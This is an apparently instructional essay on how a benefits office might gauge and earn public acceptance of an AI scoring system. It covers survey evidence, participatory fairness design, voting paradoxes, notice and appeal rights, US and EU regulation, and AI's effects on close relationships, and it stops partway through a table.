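A benefits office that wants to know whether people would accept its scoring system could start with the many national opinion polls on AI. In the United States, the results are mostly unfavorable to AI. But these polls provide very little information about any particular system, so the office would also need to ask people what they think of its own use of AI and why.

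### American opinion in late 2026

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five national surveys for the website Our World in Data. All five used probability samples, meaning that the pollster picked people at random. Many cheaper polls let anyone sign up, and their results can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question and found that 3 per cent did.

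In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent were equally concerned and excited. Gallup also found that only 9 per cent had a positive view. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34 per cent said more good and 55 per cent said more harm. The wording clearly affects how many people give a favourable answer, but critics outnumbered supporters in every survey. Critics also felt more strongly. In an October survey by Ipsos, 17 per cent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 per cent called it "extremely good".

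Opinion of AI has worsened since 2021, when Pew first asked its question. Concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one then, and the ratio is now more than five to one. Pew surveyed another 5,273 adults in October 2026 for *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026). A larger share than before worried that AI was moving too fast, and a much larger share expected it to harm schools and the environment. *Americans have majorly soured on AI this year, Pew poll finds* (Bonk, 2026) adds that people were especially wary of its effects on the news and on human relationships. The environmental worry probably includes some opposition to data centres, which house the computers that AI systems run on.

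Questions about AI in one field are more useful than questions about AI in general. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60 per cent of adults were uncomfortable with AI being involved in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30 per cent were comfortable. More people were open to AI translating for patients than to any other use in the survey, and the fewest were open to it deciding insurance claims. About half thought AI would worsen relations between patients and doctors.

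### Opinion in other countries

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and a similar number in summer 2023. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in making decisions rose from 23 to 30 per cent, and the share who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18 to 26 per cent. Differences by gender, education and language region also grew.

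In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 country samples. They sorted people into 11 profiles by their general values, and the share who judged AI favourably ranged from 49.1 to 62.2 per cent across the profiles. The best predictor of a favourable view was optimism about science and technology in general, so people's ratings of AI may partly reflect their attitudes to technology as a whole.

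A benefits office should be careful about applying results from other countries. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) examined how willing 30,994 people in 35 countries were to give AI socially important roles. Countries still differed by nearly 30 percentage points after adjusting for people's attitudes and circumstances.

Kiss (2025) found that acceptance of AI was lower in more democratic countries, after controlling for AI literacy and demographics. Perhaps citizens of democracies are more used to objecting, or people elsewhere are more guarded with pollsters. If either explanation is right, higher acceptance in a country does not mean that AI is better justified there.

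### What a general poll cannot show

A general poll question about AI does not show what people are concerned about or which uses they would accept. Someone who says she is concerned may be thinking of her job, her daughter's homework or a data centre planned for the end of her road. She might have no objection to a benefits office's scoring system, or she might object strongly. The question also gives her no information about how often the system is wrong or what happens to people it flags.

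A national sample also includes few of the people affected. If a poll of 1,000 adults included 50 who received the benefit, the margin of error for those 50 would be about 14 percentage points.

Even a question about a particular use of AI can miss people's doubts if it asks only for an overall verdict. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), participants on average slightly agreed that the benefits of AI legal advice outweighed the risks (3.29 on a scale from 1 to 5), but rated AI's fairness just below the midpoint, at 2.92.

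### Rating 100 uses of AI

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (2025) is the most systematic attempt to explain why people accept some uses of AI and reject others. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues recruited 589 Americans through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and matched them to the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant rated 12 uses of AI, drawn at random from a list of either 50 personal or 50 organisational uses, so about 70 people rated each use.

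Participants first ticked which of five qualities applied to each use: it is risky, it benefits someone, it is dishonest, it is unnatural, or it reduces accountability. They then rated how acceptable the use was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting AI make decisions about launching nuclear bombs to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

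Using AI to detect fraud in financial transactions scored 5.60, but using it to determine eligibility for government benefits scored only 3.59. A welfare fraud score like Rotterdam's resembles both uses. A city could cite the first figure to claim that people firmly accept such systems, while its critics could cite the second to argue that people mildly reject them.

The researchers then tested how well the five qualities predicted acceptability. They fitted a formula to 99 of the uses, predicted the rating of the one left out, and repeated this for every use. The predictions accounted for 91.4 per cent of the variance in average acceptability across uses. A formula with only risk and benefit accounted for 69.6 per cent. The other qualities matter in cases such as using AI to make an online dating profile more attractive. Only 19 per cent of raters thought this risky, but 84 per cent thought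 it dishonest, and its average acceptability rating was 3.23.

These are predictions of average ratings, and individual ratings are much less predictable. Only about 37 per cent of their variation came from differences between the uses, and the rest came from differences between people and from chance.

The 91.4 per cent is also hard to interpret, because someone who dislikes a use may tick every bad quality on the list, and her ticks would then only repeat her overall judgement. To check for this, Eriksson and colleagues separated the people who found a use acceptable from those who found it unacceptable, and gave the two groups' ticks equal weight. The qualities then predicted 46.6 per cent of the variance. This check is probably too strict, because it also removes some real differences in how people see a use, but it suggests that the first figure is too high.

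Judging by the boxes they ticked, supporters and opponents largely agreed about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly at all about which were beneficial (0.20).

### What the formula predicts for an organisation

For organisational uses, the formula starts at 5.92 and adds or subtracts an amount for each quality. Suppose 50 per cent of people think a benefits office's system is risky, 60 per cent think it benefits someone, and the other percentages are as shown in the table.

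| Quality | Share of people who tick it | Coefficient | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.5 | −1.64 | −0.82 |
| Benefit | 0.6 | +1.05 | +0.63 |
| Dishonesty | 0.2 | −2.27 | −0.45 |
| Unnaturalness | 0.3 | −2.62 | −0.79 |
| Reduced accountability | 0.5 | −0.99 | −0.50 |

The predicted acceptability is about 4.0, which is neutral. If the share of people who thought the system reduced accountability fell from 50% to 10%, the prediction would rise to about 4.4.

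Naming an official who answers for every decision might not gain the office 0.4 points. The coefficients come from comparing different uses, and the study did not test whether making a use more accountable changes its rating. Uses that seem to reduce accountability also tend to seem risky, and they may share other features that the study did not measure. The office might also appoint the official without changing what people believe, particularly if they already distrust the office. The formula's error can also be larger than the predicted gain. For AI that determines eligibility for benefits, the formula gives about 4.06, almost half a point above the actual rating.

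The coefficients still help the office decide what to investigate. For personal uses, perceived benefit had the largest coefficient, at 2.72, while reduced accountability made almost no difference. For organisational uses, accountability mattered and the coefficient for benefit was not statistically significant. An office that advertises how much money its system saves may therefore be emphasising something claimants care about less than accountability.

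Finding out whether a change causes acceptance requires an experiment. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) describes one with 302 participants. About half considered AI that checks whether people comply with moral standards, and the others considered AI that makes moral decisions itself. Preference for AI was modestly higher in the first group, by about a third of a standard deviation, and more people in that group mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives (35 per cent, against 18). However, the participants were considering AI in the abstract, and claimants whose own compliance is in question may feel differently.

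### Risk, benefit and the views of experts

In an earlier German study, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people about 71 things that AI might do within ten years, such as driving cars or destroying many jobs. Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.4 per cent of the variance in how positively people rated these developments on average, and benefit had the greater weight. Perceived likelihood made no significant difference to the ratings.

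The American figure of 69.6 per cent probably differs because the studies asked different questions. The German study asked whether a development would be useful and whether it would be positive, which are nearly the same question. Eriksson and colleagues asked whether it was acceptable for a person or an organisation to do something. They suggest that people judging someone's conduct also care about matters such as honesty.

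In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 119 academic AI experts to rate the same 71 statements. The table gives average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25.2 | +12.7 |
| Risk | +19.3 | +34.7 |
| Benefit | +15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

Experts also gave risk less weight than the public did. In their overall judgements, benefit counted about 3.2 times as much as risk, while for the public it counted about twice as much. This suggests that an expert and a claimant who agreed on all the facts about a scoring system could still disagree about whether it was worthwhile, and explaining the technology to the claimant would not resolve the disagreement.

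The study does not show that expertise causes the difference, because the two groups also differed in sex and age. The experts were 78 per cent male with a median age of 36.5, while the public sample was about half female with a median age of 51. The experts were also not always more optimistic. They thought it more likely than the public did that AI would favour certain groups of people, so the public may be underestimating the problem that matters most for equity. The public, however, thought AI would probably lead to loneliness, while the experts thought it probably would not.

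### The reasons people give

Multiple-choice questions limit people to the reasons that researchers thought of. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, let 197 Americans write their own. Each participant considered five of ten possible uses of AI. For each use, they said whether it should be developed, explained why, and described what would change their mind.

About 84 per cent of the answers favoured developing the personal uses, which all concerned health, such as an app that suggests healthier food. Only about 59 per cent favoured the professional uses, in which AI would do a job that people do now. One professional use was to interview applicants for government programmes and decide whether they were eligible. Opinions on it were sharply divided, and 74 per cent of the reasons people gave involved fairness, the highest share for any use. People on both sides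 cited fairness. One supporter hoped AI would be less biased than human officials, and another participant would accept it only if it screened applications and left the decisions to people.

Most people reasoned about costs and benefits, but some appealed to a rule, such as that children need a human teacher. Such rules were most common for the two uses with the least support, an AI schoolteacher and an AI lawyer. Better accuracy would not resolve these objections, but it might resolve many of the others, since about 53 per cent of the conditions people gave for changing their minds concerned how well the system worked. About 42 per cent concerned effects on society, such as lost jobs. A language model sorted the answers into these categories, and its agreement with human coders on a sample ranged from moderate to almost perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

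Support for the professional uses was about 18 percentage points lower among people who often experienced discrimination, after allowing for other characteristics. The sample was small, but an organisation that surveys only the average citizen could easily miss such a difference.

### Why experience and acceptance may rise together

In Eriksson and colleagues' study, people with more experience of AI tended to find its uses more acceptable (a correlation of 0.22). The uses that people had more experience of also tended to be more acceptable, with correlations of about 0.7. A company might infer that people will accept its system once they get used to it.

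Acceptance could instead lead to use, because people who approve of a tool are more likely to try it. A third factor could also produce both. A tool that saves an hour of typing will attract users and approval, and someone enthusiastic about all technology will use and accept more of it. Eriksson and colleagues point out that experience and acceptance also went together for organisational uses, which people often do not choose. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation but does not rule out a common cause.

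Trends over time are also hard to reconcile with the idea that familiarity alone makes people accept AI. Acceptance in Switzerland fell while ChatGPT was making AI familiar to millions, and Quinnipiac reported in March 2026 that Americans were using AI more while their views of it were becoming more negative. These trends do not prove that experience puts people off, since news coverage and much else changed too. Knowledge does not have a simple effect either. In the study by Mun and colleagues, people who often used generative AI were more accepting, while those who knew more about AI ethics were less so.

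The kind of experience people have had with AI must also matter. Their opinion of a chatbot that polishes their emails is weak evidence of how they would feel after a fraud investigation that used AI. An organisation could learn more by introducing its system in randomly chosen offices first and surveying the same people in all its offices before and after the introduction.

### Surveying the people a system affects

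The benefits office should draw its sample from its list of claimants. If a tenth of claimants were newcomers, a simple random sample of 400 would include about 40 of them, and the margin of error for newcomers would be about 15 points. Sampling 400 newcomers and 400 settled residents would reduce it to about 5 points. The office should also report each group's answers separately. If 80 per cent of settled residents and 30 per cent of newcomers accepted the system, the overall figure would be 75 per cent, which would hide that most newcomers did not accept it.

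Claimants may be afraid to criticise the body that pays them, as Imane was in Rotterdam. An outside organisation should therefore run the survey, in the claimants' own languages, and give the office only totals. The most frightened people may still not reply, so the organisation should compare response rates between groups and try to reach non-respondents through advice centres.

People need a short, specific description of the system before they answer questions about it. The description should explain what the score is for, how often it wrongly flags correct claims in each group, and what an investigation involves. It should also describe the alternative, such as selection by caseworkers or at random, because a claimant who dislikes the score may be even less happy to be selected on a caseworker's hunch. Researchers can then ask a question or two to check that people have understood.

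The survey should include separate questions on whether the system is acceptable in general and whether people would accept its use on their own claim. Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, asked 200 American adults about 12 imagined uses of chatbots and robots in homes and hospitals. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's scores for being glad that a service existed for others averaged 0.20 higher than their scores for being willing to seek it themselves. Some may have had no need for the service, but a survey with questions only about other people would have made the services look more welcome than they were.

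Researchers should ask people an open question about their reasons before showing them any list of qualities, so that the list does not suggest answers. They should also ask an open question about what would change people's minds.

The office can also test the predicted gain of 0.4 points from greater accountability with an experiment in the survey. Half the participants, chosen at random, would read a description which says that a named official answers for every decision, and the others would read the same description without that sentence. If ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, about 400 people in each half would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.4.

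Even this survey would only measure how people react to a description. Reading about a home visit is very different from having an investigator count the toothbrushes in your home, so the office should repeat the survey some months after launch and report the views of wrongly flagged claimants separately.

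## Giving affected people a say, reasons and an appeal

A benefits office can survey claimants about its scoring system, but it still writes the rules and decides what to do with the answers. It could go further by letting claimants help set its fairness requirements, giving them reasons for its decisions and hearing their appeals.

### Why good performance may not be enough

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that an AI system can be well aligned and still lack legitimacy. For him, alignment concerns whether a system has the right objectives and behaves safely, while legitimacy depends on whether the people subject to a power recognise it as rightful. It therefore also matters who set the objectives and what entitled them to do so.

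His main example is social media. Platforms let far more people publish and organise than before, but the public still questioned why a few companies should make the rules for online speech. The example is imperfect because people also blamed the platforms for harming users, so part of the backlash was about performance.

Abiri proposes three principles. Integration means making rules through institutions that a community already recognises as having authority, such as a legislature. The elected city council, not the consultancy that built the model, would then adopt the benefits office's limit on false positive rates. Familiarity means presenting rules and reasons in forms people know how to use, such as a plain-language rulebook with a log of changes. Contestation means that people can have a decision reviewed within a published time limit by someone impartial who can see the records and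 correct mistakes.

Equal results across groups would not alone satisfy these principles. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) gives the example of a hiring tool that recommends applicants from different groups at equal rates. Applicants may still have no way to correct its results, and the developers may have excluded disabled people from the design process.

People can also see a power as legitimate when it does not deserve to be. Abiri cites a 2021 study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which Chinese respondents saw policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate when they had legal form, despite the lack of guaranteed rights or independent courts. A benefits office might likewise win trust through well-ordered rules while its system treated newcomers unfairly. Legitimacy in Abiri's sense therefore cannot replace a moral assessment of the system.

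### Fair procedures and unwelcome decisions

Abiri relies heavily on Tom Tyler, a psychologist who studies why people obey the law. Tyler found that people more readily accept decisions, even unfavorable ones, when the authority listens to them, acts neutrally, treats them with respect and explains its reasons.

The two main explanations for why people value a fair procedure are that it corrects mistakes and that it shows the authority respects them. If the first explanation is right, people should value an appeal more when a system makes more mistakes.

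*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tested this prediction with 1,919 American job seekers. Each participant chose eight times between two imaginary hiring systems whose features varied at random. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that a participant would choose a system.

| Feature | Increase (percentage points) |
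|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human assessment from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

As wrongful rejections rose from 10 to 30 per cent, the value of an appeal, the human option and the audit each changed by no more than the 5 points that the researchers had set in advance as negligible. This counts against the simplest version of the correction theory. It does not prove that people value respect instead, because participants may have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made so many mistakes. The choices were also hypothetical, and the appeals took no time or effort.

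Audits and individual reviews detect different problems, so employers should not conclude from the table that audits matter least. A rejected applicant can ask for a review of her own case, but she cannot see that a system rejects women more often than men. Detecting that requires comparing many applicants, as an audit does.

Wang and colleagues also found that participants rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI at 3.24 out of 5, but the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85. A steady flow of applications is therefore poor evidence that applicants consider the system legitimate.

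### Letting affected people write the criteria

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people with no AI training to define fairness for a system that labels loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Participants first described fairness in their own words, then turned their ideas into measurable criteria with the help of a researcher and software for building formulas. Sessions lasted about 95 minutes.

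The participants wrote 47 criteria. Only 15 used a standard fairness measure unchanged, and 13 of those compared groups outside the usual protected categories. One participant, for example, wanted unskilled workers who would repay a loan to have the same chance of approval as other workers who would repay. Three participants worked out the false negative rate, which the researchers had not shown them.

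Another 18 criteria concerned the information the model uses, and ten of these excluded inputs such as gender. As Rotterdam's language data showed, a model can often recover excluded information from other inputs. The exercise therefore gave better guidance on which differences people consider irrelevant than on how to keep those differences out of a decision. An office could adopt participants' views on the first point, ask its engineers about the second, and then show participants the results. It would also need a wider range of participants than the study, which recruited through a university.

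Citizens' panels give people more time and let them hear one another. Organisers choose members by lot so that the panel resembles the population, present them with arguments from opposing sides, and moderate their discussions. In 2019, two 18-member British citizens' juries spent five days considering whether AI should explain its decisions even if this made it less accurate. They preferred accuracy in medical cases, such as diagnosing strokes, but valued explanations at least as highly in recruitment and criminal justice.

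A panel chosen by lot may include very few newcomers, as may a simple random survey. The office could reserve more places for them, but it should then explain openly why the panel's makeup differs from that of all claimants.

### Public input into a language model's principles

AI companies have run larger exercises on the principles that guide their language models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes through Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote. They fell into two groups, which agreed on most statements but disagreed on some, such as whether AI should put the common good before individual liberty.

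The organisers turned the statements that had support in both groups into a set of written principles. About half of the ideas in them also appeared in Anthropic's own principles at the time. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people.

Anthropic then trained one model on each set of principles. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test of stereotypes covering nine social categories. It was a research model, not a product, but Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise to those it used for Claude 3. That principle was about being understanding of disabled people and accessible to them.

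In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to contested requests and explain their rankings. It compared the results with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and reported that participants largely agreed with it. OpenAI changed some passages in response to the results and rejected or postponed other proposals. Anthropic's exercise is better evidence that public input can change a model's behaviour, because Anthropic compared two trained models.

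In both exercises, the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Abiri's proposal, "public constitutional AI", would move that authority to the public. A legislature, regulator or other recognised public body would adopt a model's principles, publish its reasons and amend the principles through public procedures. Auditors could then check the model's behaviour against the published text. But a government with this power could write its own political views into a model that millions of people use.

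### Combining conflicting views

The participants in Luo and colleagues' study worked separately, so nobody had to reconcile their 47 criteria. But a benefits office has to choose one set of requirements, and a majority vote may not produce a stable choice.

Suppose a panel of three people ranks three fairness measures:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Equal false positive rates | Equal precision | Equal flag rates |
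| Emil | Equal precision | Equal flag rates | Equal false positive rates |
| Fay | Equal flag rates | Equal false positive rates | Equal precision |

Dina and Fay prefer equal false positive rates to equal precision. Dina and Emil prefer equal precision to equal flag rates. Emil and Fay prefer equal flag rates to equal false positive rates. Each measure therefore loses to another by two votes to one, although every member has a consistent ranking.

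This gives great power to whoever sets the order of voting, because the measure left out of the first vote always wins. If the panel first votes between false positive rates and precision, false positive rates win but then lose to flag rates. If it first votes between precision and flag rates, precision wins but then loses to false positive rates.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No method can turn every set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions: the group prefers X to Y if everyone does, its choice between X and Y depends only on how people rank those two, and no single person always gets their way.

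Some disputes do not produce cycles. Suppose the panel has chosen a measure and is now voting on the largest gap to allow. Dina wants 5 points, Emil 10 and Fay 20. If each prefers limits closer to their own, 10 points beats any other limit, because Emil and one of the others will support it. An office may therefore find it easier to hold a vote on a numerical limit than on a choice of measure. For the measure, the office could ask the panel to discuss which harm matters most, and could publish the order of voting in advance.

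The people affected by a system may also want incompatible things because they have different roles. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) describes discussions about how Kiva, a website where people lend money, should order the loans it displays. Kiva could promote loans that are running out of time, which would help those borrowers, or let lenders sort the list as they like. One participant likened the first approach to "playing God", arguing that lenders should have some choice about what is fair.

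### Majorities that endorse unfair treatment

A vote can also produce a clear result that is unjust. If most residents want newcomers to face extra investigations regardless of the evidence, their votes do not make the policy fair.

Polis offers some protection through a score that Anthropic's exercise used to find common ground. Leaving aside a small correction for the number of votes, the score multiplies the share of each group that agrees:

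score = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

Suppose one group has 800 members and the other 200. If 90 per cent of the large group and 10 per cent of the small group support a proposal, it has 74 per cent support overall but scores 0.09. A proposal with 70 per cent support in both groups has less support overall but scores 0.49.

The protection has two gaps. Polis forms groups from voting patterns, so it may not detect newcomers as a group if they agree with everyone else on most subjects. The score can also be as low for a measure that protects a minority as for one that harms it. If 90 per cent of the small group and 10 per cent of the large group wanted officials to phone newcomers in their own language before investigating them, that proposal would score 0.09 too.

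For this reason, a public body should exclude some matters from the vote, such as whether the system may discriminate by ethnicity. Constitutions and equality laws already do this, and legislatures can change them through public procedures. The panel could then decide questions that reasonable people disagree about, such as how to balance missed errors against needless investigations.

### Consultation that changes nothing

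Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council about Smart Check and then went ahead against the council's advice. Abiri warns of "ceremonies of consultation without voice", which make an organisation appear to listen.

Wang and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment on procedural justice by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, in which people judged a procedure fairer when they had a say, even if it came too late to affect the decision. An organisation could exploit this by consulting people after it has made its decision. However, Abiri argues that such procedures reduce legitimacy once people see them as theatre, so the benefit may not last.

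Before consulting claimants, an office should state what it is willing to change, including whether it would abandon the system. It can be right to reject a proposal, for instance one that would be unlawful or harm another group. After the consultation, it should publish each substantial proposal with its response and reasons, so that claimants can see whether anything has changed.

### Notices, reasons and human review

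Having a say in the rules does not help a claimant who never learns that an AI system has scored her. She also needs notice before the decision, reasons afterwards, and a review if she disagrees. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, enacted in 2026, includes a version of all three.

The organisation must clearly and conspicuously tell people that it uses an automated system in a decision affecting them, and how to find out more. A prominent public notice or link near where people deal with the organisation is enough. Many people will scroll past such a link, especially if they are struggling with a form in a second language. California requires more detail. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a notice there must cover the kinds of personal information that affect the output, the part a human plays, and the alternative for people who opt out. A longer notice is more useful to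 a careful reader, but fewer people will finish it. An organisation can test either kind of notice by asking people afterwards whether they knew about the system.

After an adverse decision, Colorado gives the organisation 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the system's role in it. The statute does not expressly require it to identify the facts that counted against the person. Without those facts, she cannot tell whether there is a mistake to correct. A better statement from a benefits office might read:

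> We are checking your claim because you reported rent of €640 in March, but your landlord reported €460. Our scoring system flagged the difference, and an official agreed that we should check it. If the landlord's figure is wrong, phone us by 12 May. You can speak to us in your own language. We will keep paying you during the check.

Some systems cannot supply such a reason. Rotterdam's score combined 500 decision trees, so the same input could raise or lower it depending on many others. A language model can write a fluent explanation that does not describe what produced its answer. Abiri suggests that where explaining individual decisions is not feasible, organisations can publish the system's general principles, send short reason letters for important decisions and offer an appeal. That may be enough for a search engine, but a benefits office that cannot give claimants a true reason they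 can respond to should consider a simpler system.

Colorado's definition of meaningful human review requires reviewers to be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not simply default to the system's output. They must also have enough information to understand the system's limits and the main factors behind its output. Reviewers may still defer to the system, as people did when they screened résumés with biased AI recommendations. Wang and colleagues note that reviewers can also make decisions less accurate when they intervene. An organisation can test reviewers, such as recruiters, by giving them cases that contain known mistakes.

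Appeals can also widen inequality. Suppose the benefits office stops payments on flagged claims and restores them to every wrongly flagged person who appeals. Among people with correct claims, the system wrongly flags 100 of the 500 newcomers and 60 of the 700 settled residents. If a fifth of the wrongly flagged newcomers and half of the wrongly flagged settled residents appeal, 80 newcomers and 30 settled residents still lose their payments. Newcomers with correct claims were 2.3 times as likely as settled residents with correct claims to be flagged, but after appeals they are 3.7 times as likely to be left without payments. The office could avoid this by having an official review every flag before it stops any payment.

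### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems before they harm anyone. It treats systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits as high-risk. Their providers must look for and correct biases, and the organisations that use them must arrange human oversight. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them.

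Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

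The regulation's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance harder than expected. That is a fair reason not to penalise companies yet, but people affected by these systems will wait longer for protection. The regulation also allows more organisations to process sensitive data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. This eases the conflict between auditing for bias and protecting privacy.

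Data protection law gives Europeans a qualified right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and to have a person intervene and contest the result. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so having an employee approve every score may not exempt an organisation.

New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower. It requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and a notice to candidates. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the law sets no pass mark. Publishing the figures puts pressure on employers, but the law gives rejected applicants little help. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, though the employer does not have to provide one. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 paper and found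 audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have needed an audit, since the law covers only certain tools and leaves employers considerable discretion over whether theirs qualify.

Colorado has shifted the focus of its AI law from preventing discrimination towards individual rights. In May 2026 the state repealed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect and replaced it with a law that has no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay it.

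People can correct inaccurate personal data but not a score, and they can get a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law also exempts some fraud-prevention activities, so it might not cover a system like Rotterdam's. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that many likely users of these systems are exempt and that individuals cannot sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 must first give an organisation 60 days to correct an alleged violation.

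The state's draft rules would presume that a system influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed its output and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this presumption would also cover a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently. He is right that agreement does not prove influence. But applicants cannot know how a reviewer reached a decision, while employers can keep records and, under the draft, use evidence to rebut the presumption. The Chamber also opposes giving people their scores, because disclosure could help fraudsters or competitors work out how a model operates. That is a reason to withhold some details of a fraud model, but a weak reason to withhold an applicant's own hiring score from her.

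California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, generally require businesses to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. They apply only where a system substantially replaces human judgement, so they cover fewer systems than Colorado's law, but they give people a stronger right.

### Ideological neutrality in government purchases

The US federal government has used its purchasing to influence how language models treat contested values. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy models that follow two principles. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), describes both. "Truth-seeking" models give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideologically neutral" models are nonpartisan, and their developers must not intentionally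 build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies (Government Executive, 2025). The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, introduced its own AI contract terms on 19 October. It had made some changes that industry groups requested during public comment (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of an earlier draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The Pentagon issued its own purchasing guidance in October.

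There is a good case for some rule of this kind, because officials serve people of every political view and should not rely on a tool that secretly favours one party. An elected president issued the order, so it comes from a recognised public authority, as Abiri's principle of integration requires.

It is hard to decide what counts as neutral. The order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a harmful ideology. But when a user asks a model whether an employer should make extra efforts to recruit an under-represented group, both "yes" and "no" express a view about fairness. Formal equality is one position in that dispute, so requiring it would not make a model neutral. A later administration could also use the same purchasing power to impose the opposite view.

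The rule should cause less trouble where the law settles the answer. For example, a model that explains when employers must accommodate a hijab is giving accurate information. The exception for judgements that users request or can see also leaves room for equity requirements. A benefits agency could openly instruct a model that summarises claimants' files to include any recorded reason for a missed appointment. Officials could read the instruction, and claimants could challenge it if the agency published it.

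## Checking effects on close relationships

A language model that gives every user equally good answers and follows principles the public helped to write can still change how its users get on with their partners, friends and relatives, whom nobody consulted. Many Americans are wary of AI's effect on human relationships, but researchers have only recently begun to measure it. Most of them measure loneliness, the feeling of being isolated, but people can feel lonely even when they have plenty of company, so the more useful studies also record how much time people spend with others.

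### Three explanations and what each predicts

Suppose Nadia has moved to a new city for work and uses an AI assistant every day. She used to phone her father to ask how long to cook lentils, and now she asks the assistant. She also tells it about her quarrels with her flatmate. She is lonelier than her colleagues who don't use AI.

An AI may weaken a person's close relationships by replacing contact with people. It can take up time she would have spent with them, or remove her reasons to ask them for help. For example, a woman who used to call her father with questions about cooking may now ask the AI instead. A call about lentils took only four minutes, but her father would also ask about her job.

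The AI system may instead be making Nadia less lonely than she would be without it. It might comfort her, let her rehearse a difficult conversation with her flatmate, or help her finish work early enough to go out.

Or her loneliness may have come first, and she talks to the AI because she knows nobody in the city.

| Explanation | One survey | Repeated surveys of the same people | A trial in which randomly chosen users give up AI |
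|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces contact with people | Users are lonelier | Use rises before loneliness rises | They see more people and feel less lonely |
| AI supports people or frees their time | Users are less lonely | Use rises before loneliness falls | They see fewer people and feel lonelier |
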